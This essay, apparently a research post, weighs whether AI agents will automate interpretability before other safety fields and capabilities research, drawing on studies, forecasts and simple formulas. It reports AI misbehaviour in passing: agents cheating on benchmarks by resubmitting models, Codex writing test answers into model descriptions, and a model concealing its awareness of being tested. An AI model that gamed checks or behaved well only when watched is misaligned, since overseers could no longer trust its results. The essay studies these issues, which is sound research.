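Interpretability ranks third among the five safety areas, close behind evaluations and AI control. The ratings average the forecaster's judgements with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the forecaster's more weight. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, was unsure of both the ratings and the weights, and warned that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The model also doesn't account for how well work can run in parallel, which is one of interpretability's main strengths.

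The two rankings disagree most about feedback. One gives interpretability 5 out of 5 and the other 3.88 out of 10. If the second used 10 instead, interpretability's average would be

5.53 + 2.5 × (10 − 3.88) / 8.6 ≈ 7.3,

where 8.6 is the sum of the weights. That would put it far ahead of the other safety areas, and even a feedback rating of 5.3 would put it narrowly first. Interpretability's place therefore depends largely on how well people can check explanations. Both rankings agree that it will come before alignment theory.

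### Agents that fix known failures

The safety work that agents have perhaps automated furthest is training models out of known bad behaviour, which neither ranking lists as a safety field. In an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, four agents surveyed the literature on each of ten failures. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Each half-hour training run used a small open-weight model and one Nvidia H200 GPU.

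On each benchmark, the score was

gap closed = (new result − starting result) / (1 − starting result),

where 1 is a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, instead of the 50% that an ordinary average would give. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving only the easiest.

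Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, plots the best result for each failure. The agents closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 26% for sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

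The 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five would cost

5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128

to reach that point, not counting the GPUs. A researcher who used the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200.

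The contest favoured the agents, though. Each person submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and say researchers at leading labs might have done better.

The methods may also have weakened the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly damaged a model's general abilities. They report that scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, though every drop was within the margin of error. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

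In a further experiment, closer to what a developer might do, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The score covers only the same ten failures.

Agents have probably gone further here than in interpretability. Their best interpretability scores in SAEScientist-Bench were well below the experts', though that contest favoured the experts. The closest interpretability work to the study by Chen and colleagues is Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a search on synthetic data that scored 0.97. In the comments, another researcher reported that a team of Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same test with a different approach.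 Neither researcher has shown that the gains hold on real language models. Chen and colleagues could measure the behaviour they cared about in a real model, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against.

This lead applies only to failures that someone can already measure. Agents have no score to raise if nobody has noticed the failure, and each attempt takes much longer if the failure appears only during days of work. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to tasks that are hard to supervise.

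Scalable oversight also depends on a substitute measure. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes the earlier experiment in which agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong model for AI much smarter than them. The experiment shows that agents can optimise the substitute, but it is weaker evidence that they can automate the field.

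### Mathematics

In March 2026, Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-specified mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. AI then made very fast progress in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results that solved or made substantial progress on ten more open problems.

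*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on October 6. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most important open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation method is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast way to do it is likely to exist. Three computer scientists had rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Interpretability agents have not produced a result of comparable importance in their own field.

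The Unique Games proof comes with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Some of OpenAI's results have no Lean version, and Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of these could have issues.

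Interpretability has no equivalent of Lean, partly because its questions are less precise. Mathematicians could state the Unique Games Conjecture exactly without having a proof. A researcher who asks what head 10.7 does also has to choose the terms in which to describe it, and finding a good description, such as "copy suppression", is much of the discovery.

A proof also covers every case, while experiments cover only the inputs that somebody tried. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible 15-token texts is

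50,000¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

No one can test a network on more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. A network is a mathematical object, so researchers can in principle prove that it has some property on every input. But they would first have to define the property, and researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of deception.

Certainty also lets mathematicians build on one another's work safely. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, anyone can use it in a longer proof without checking it again. Suppose instead that an account of a model depends on 20 findings, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

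0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Agents can produce interpretability findings quickly, but they can't keep basing new findings on earlier ones for long without rechecking the earlier ones.

Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found much of its proof unclear, even though the theorem is true. But an explanation of a model that nobody can follow wouldn't give people the understanding described in the strong conclusion. AI has automated proving difficult theorems before explaining the proofs, and explaining is the part that most resembles interpretability.

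### Laboratory science

Interpretability's advantages are clearest when it is compared with laboratory science. Carlsmith calls research on AI models an "unusually empowered empirical discipline" because researchers have access to the models and can run experiments on them quickly.

Speed matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. An agent whose experiments take 30 minutes can complete 48 rounds in a day, while a biologist who has to grow cells for two weeks can complete 26 in a year. A bigger laboratory can run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait just as long for the results that determine what to try next.

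Money might partly offset this. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into automating fields such as biology, where the rewards include cures for diseases. But if AI starts to speed up its own development, companies may concentrate on that first.

| Field | Access to what it studies | Cost of an experiment | How well the work divides | How people check results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
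| Fixing known failures | Full, for a model's developer | About half an hour on one GPU, for small models | Well | Benchmarks and audits |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Inputs and outputs are often enough | Usually low | Well | An attack works or fails, but a test may measure the wrong thing |
| Interpretability | Full, with the weights | Low for one component, high for new tools on large models | Well for labelling, less well for whole accounts | Predictions and interventions, with no test of completeness |
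| Alignment theory | Often nothing to measure yet | Almost none | Poorly | Mostly argument |
| Mathematics | Complete, since definitions fix the objects | Low | Often well, into lemmas | Proof checkers |
| Laboratory biology | Partial | Days to months, plus materials | Well, within the limits of equipment | Repeated experiments |

By these measures, mathematics and work on fixing known failures are closer to automation than interpretability is, and evaluations and red teaming probably are too. Interpretability is closer than laboratory biology and alignment theory. It can reasonably be called one of the first sciences that AI could automate, but it isn't the first, even within AI safety.

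The order may not matter for long. One commenter on *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* expects AI to automate all the safety fields at about the same time, because models already have the technical knowledge and lack only a general ability to do exploratory research. The author replied that fields with easily verified tasks will still go first, but agreed that the others won't be far behind. A result from Tan and colleagues fits the commenter's view. Across the models they could match, rankings on SAEScientist-Bench and on a general index of AI capability correlated at 0.80, so the agents that were better at finding features were mostly the more capable models overall.

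## Will interpretability be automated before AI capabilities research?

Capabilities research shares most of the advantages that make interpretability easier to automate, so interpretability would need some other advantage to be automated first. Two good candidates are that it needs no large training runs and that researchers can test many of its claims by intervening on a model. But capabilities research has clearer measures of progress, more data and tools, and far more funding.

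### Research without large training runs

Testing a new training method eventually requires training a large model with it, because gains on small models often vanish on large ones. Interpretability researchers study existing models, and collecting activations from these models takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train them.

This difference matters if chips, more than researchers, end up limiting automated research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the argument with a formula from economics. If L is research labour and C is computing, both equal to 1 today, then

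pace = [s × C^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here s is the weight of computing in the research, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing; a negative ρ means that replacing it is difficult. With ρ = −0.2 and a fixed supply of chips, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress only about 30 times faster. If labour and computing have equal weights, the limit is (1/2)^(−5) = 32.

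Suppose that computing has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research but only 0.2 in interpretability. Adding AI researchers without adding chips would then speed up the two fields by these factors:

| Research labour, compared with today | Capabilities research | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 3,125 |

The weights are guesses, and a project that trains SAEs for every layer of a large model would need a higher weight. On these numbers interpretability has an advantage, but with ten times as much labour it gains only twice as much as capabilities research. The gap becomes large when AI labour is abundant, and by then capabilities research is already moving several times as fast as today. Much capabilities research also avoids large runs, since agents can try hundreds of ideas on small models and leave people to scale up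 the ones that work.

Interventions give interpretability a different kind of advantage because they can show what caused a result. When a new model reasons better than the old one, a capabilities researcher may struggle to say which of many changes was responsible. Interpretability researchers need to know the cause to finish their work, but capabilities researchers often don't, because a company can use a method that raises scores without knowing why it works.

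### Lermen's "asymmetric speedup"

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, and calls this an "asymmetric speedup". The argument starts from the fact that software can grade code, mathematics and reasoning problems, so developers can train agents directly on the scores. When SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, came out in 2024, the strongest model solved about 20% of the problems. By early 2026, several models solved more than 85%.

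Lermen's further claim that a model can't fake high performance on such tasks is slightly too strong. Agents do exploit badly made tests, as Codex did when it wrote test answers into its models' descriptions, but a fresh set of problems usually exposes this.

Alignment researchers want models to have properties such as honesty and a lack of interest in power, which are hard to define and even harder to score. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that capabilities researchers never do, such as how a system should act when the people it serves give it conflicting instructions.

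Lermen counts interpretability as part of alignment research but treats it as a partial exception because it has at least one benchmark, SAEBench, that tries to evaluate SAE methods on a small model. This exception is weak because Chanin's audit found that most measures in the standard SAE benchmark can't reliably tell similar SAEs apart.

Interpretability is less vulnerable than other alignment research to models recognising that they are being tested. In one set of tests that Lermen cites, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes reading its activations detected awareness of testing in 29%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the corresponding pattern inside the model, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. At least for now, a model can leave this awareness out of what it writes without hiding it from probes, so interpretability agents have evidence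 that other alignment researchers don't.

Capabilities research also improves the researcher. If C is an AI's research ability, and its rate of improvement is proportional to that ability, then

dC/dt = kC, and so C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

On this simple model, ability grows exponentially. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data and chips, or a shortage of good ideas could break the pattern. Explaining how an AI model works doesn't usually make the next interpretability agent more capable in this way. Interpretability would benefit from the better agents, but those agents would come from capabilities research.

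The volume of output may also be a bigger problem for interpretability than for capabilities research. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read working full-time. A capabilities team can leave most of that unread and look at the scores. If the purpose of interpretability is for people to understand a model, findings that nobody reads lose much of their value. An automated auditor could still act on them, but people would then have to trust the auditor.

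### The exchange under Carlsmith's essay

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research made a more general version of the argument. People can ultimately judge capabilities by hard facts, such as how much money AI earns or, later, how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. But for alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty. A company that fails to build a better model can also try again, but a failure of alignment might leave no one able to. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate as a fact of logic, and that no amount of work on automating alignment research could remove this risk.

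Carlsmith basically agreed, calling this very possible. He was also very worried that the least cautious developers would push ahead, and thought restraint on capabilities would be important even if AI could successfully take over alignment research.

Interpretability research can tolerate errors as capabilities research can, at least until a developer relies on an explanation to declare a powerful model safe. But companies don't lose revenue when a neuron is mislabeled, so the market won't correct bad explanations as it does bad products.

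Another commenter doubted that experiments alone can make an AI good at ordinary science. They had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to one team's false assumption about what it was measuring, which takes insight to notice. People can easily check a mistake that an AI points out, but they have no good way to check its report that nothing is missing.

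Carlsmith answered that capabilities research also needs this kind of insight, so companies will pay to develop it. This is fairly good news for interpretability, because an AI that notices when a reasoning benchmark measures the wrong thing could probably notice when a lie detector does. But companies would develop the skill for capabilities research and use it there at least as early as in interpretability.

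### What AI companies report about their own research

AI already does a large part of the work in capabilities research, but companies give different accounts of how much faster this makes them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

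In an interview a month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. The lab's situation may have changed in that month, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that doesn't shorten the whole process. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

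In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day, about what the whole automated search in Pando cost. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wasn't speeding up as much as these figures suggest.

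The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR was 95% confident that the true figure lay between 1.5 and 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

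Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where Lermen's argument predicts the fastest progress, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly models are improving at work that is hard to score, such as judging explanations.

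Five days later, the forecasting group AI Futures Project used METR's figures to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

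Lifland and colleagues checked this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, which also counts the speed-up from automation itself, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7 figure. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

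After a workshop on automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect full automation, while others see AI as one more software tool.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much AI speeds up interpretability. Interpretability agents can label neurons, trace some circuits and find features almost as selective as those experts choose, but they still misread their own experiments. Automating interpretability has also received less attention than automating capabilities research. As early as 2024, Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that went from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper for about $15. Tan and colleagues observe that research on self-improving AI has mostly automated model training and neglected the study of what the models learned.

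Money explains part of this neglect. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers left to found Discovery Loop. The startup aims to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research and scientific discovery, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Interpretability also has commercial uses, such as improving a model's performance or finding jailbreaks, but nobody uses them to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

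### A forecast from time horizons

The proposal to reward agents for useful interpretability methods forecasts, with 66% confidence, that interpretability will be automated between 2027 and 2030. The forecast assumes that open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new paradigms, requires AI that can complete tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. It also assumes, based on METR's work on time horizons, that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days.

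The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If the current time horizon is H₀ and the required one is H, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(H / H₀).

In March 2025, METR put the best model's time horizon at about an hour. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or 530 to 1,330 days. Going from one hour to 1,000 takes about 10 doublings, or 1,000 to 2,500 days. Counting from March 2025, these estimates run from late summer 2026 to early 2032, and the forecast's range covers the middle of that period.

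Both inputs, the doubling time and the starting point, have changed since. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead re-estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after METR had revised its measurements and tested newer models. The new starting point could be about 24 working hours, based on OpenAI's "few days". But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, so eight hours is a more cautious choice. Neither figure is a measured time horizon, which would need a stated success rate and agents working without human help.

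| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 40 hours | Time to reach 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 100–250 days | 530–1,330 days | 1,000–2,500 days |
| 8 hours, September 2026 | 4–4.5 months | 9–10 months | 28–31 months |
| 24 hours, September 2026 | 4–4.5 months | about 3 months | 22–24 months |

On the newer figures, agents reach 40-hour tasks between December 2026 and summer 2027, and 1,000-hour tasks between mid-2028 and spring 2029. These dates are slightly earlier than those in the original forecast. The range is narrower only because the table leaves out most of the uncertainty.

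The weakest input is the required length. The same forecasters use a similar method to predict when a company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that this takes a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, then cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If replacing engineers takes a year, or about 2,000 working hours, then 1,000 hours looks optimistic for inventing new kinds of interpretability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists this uncertainty among the method's "huge weaknesses" and adds that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the doubling will speed up.

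Working in parallel could also make the date earlier. Many research projects take months because people do separate pieces one after another. If agents can do those pieces at the same time, the required horizon is only the length of the longest series of steps that must be done in order, so a 1,000-hour project might need an agent that can handle only 100-hour tasks.

### A small lead at best

The same formula shows why being easier to automate may not bring interpretability forward by much. If both fields depend on the same growing ability, and capabilities research requires a longer horizon, then

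lead = doubling time × log₂(horizon for capabilities research / horizon for interpretability).

Suppose the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every four months. If interpretability needs agents that can handle tasks only half as long as capabilities research does, it will be automated four months earlier. If it needs only a tenth of the length, the lead is about 13 months. If automated capabilities research then cuts the doubling time to two months, the lead halves. But if interpretability needs agents that can handle longer tasks, because deciding what counts as an explanation is harder than raising a score, it will be automated later by the same arithmetic.

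Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between SAEScientist-Bench scores and a general capability index, which is evidence that the two fields depend on the same ability. To find a good SAE feature, an agent has to plan experiments, write useful test cases, keep track of results and notice when they contradict a guess. Those skills are just as useful for improving a training method. A developer who wants a better interpretability agent can therefore get much of the improvement by waiting for a better general model.

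The correlation of 0.80 comes from at most ten models at one point in time on a single narrow task, and it leaves about a third of the variation in rankings unexplained. It also doesn't establish on its own which field will be automated first, since people could build better general models without automating capabilities research. But it is evidence against interpretability agents becoming excellent years before AI is good at research in general.

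The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves even less time for interpretability to be automated first. A system that can replace the best human AI researchers could presumably do interpretability research too. If one arrives in 2027, interpretability would have to be almost fully automated within months to come first by any useful margin, and agents are still weak at interpreting experiments. On current evidence, capabilities research is more likely to be fully automated at about the same time as interpretability, or before it. Routine interpretability work, such as labelling components, may well be automated earlier, but so may routine coding.

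### What could still change the order

The AI skills that interpretability and capabilities research share roughly determine when each field can be automated, but people's decisions can move either date. Building better tools is the cheapest way to start speeding up interpretability. A few weeks of engineering might give agents the steering tool they lacked in SAEScientist-Bench, and a better general model wouldn't supply it. Better ways to score interpretability research would help more, and a funder outside the big companies could pay for the about 25 tasks needed for the proposed reward for interpretability methods.

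Computing is harder to redirect. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and alignment, but says it can't assume that progress there will keep pace. Chips that nobody reserves can quickly go to other work, as happened in August 2026 when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding early signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. OpenAI staff reported that researchers had found other uses for the chips.

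A pause in training could help interpretability more than most other fields, because agents can keep studying existing models. By late November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with a four-month doubling time. A delay of several months would give interpretability agents a real chance to catch up if the company assigned them the idle chips, though they would have to do so with the models available at the time.
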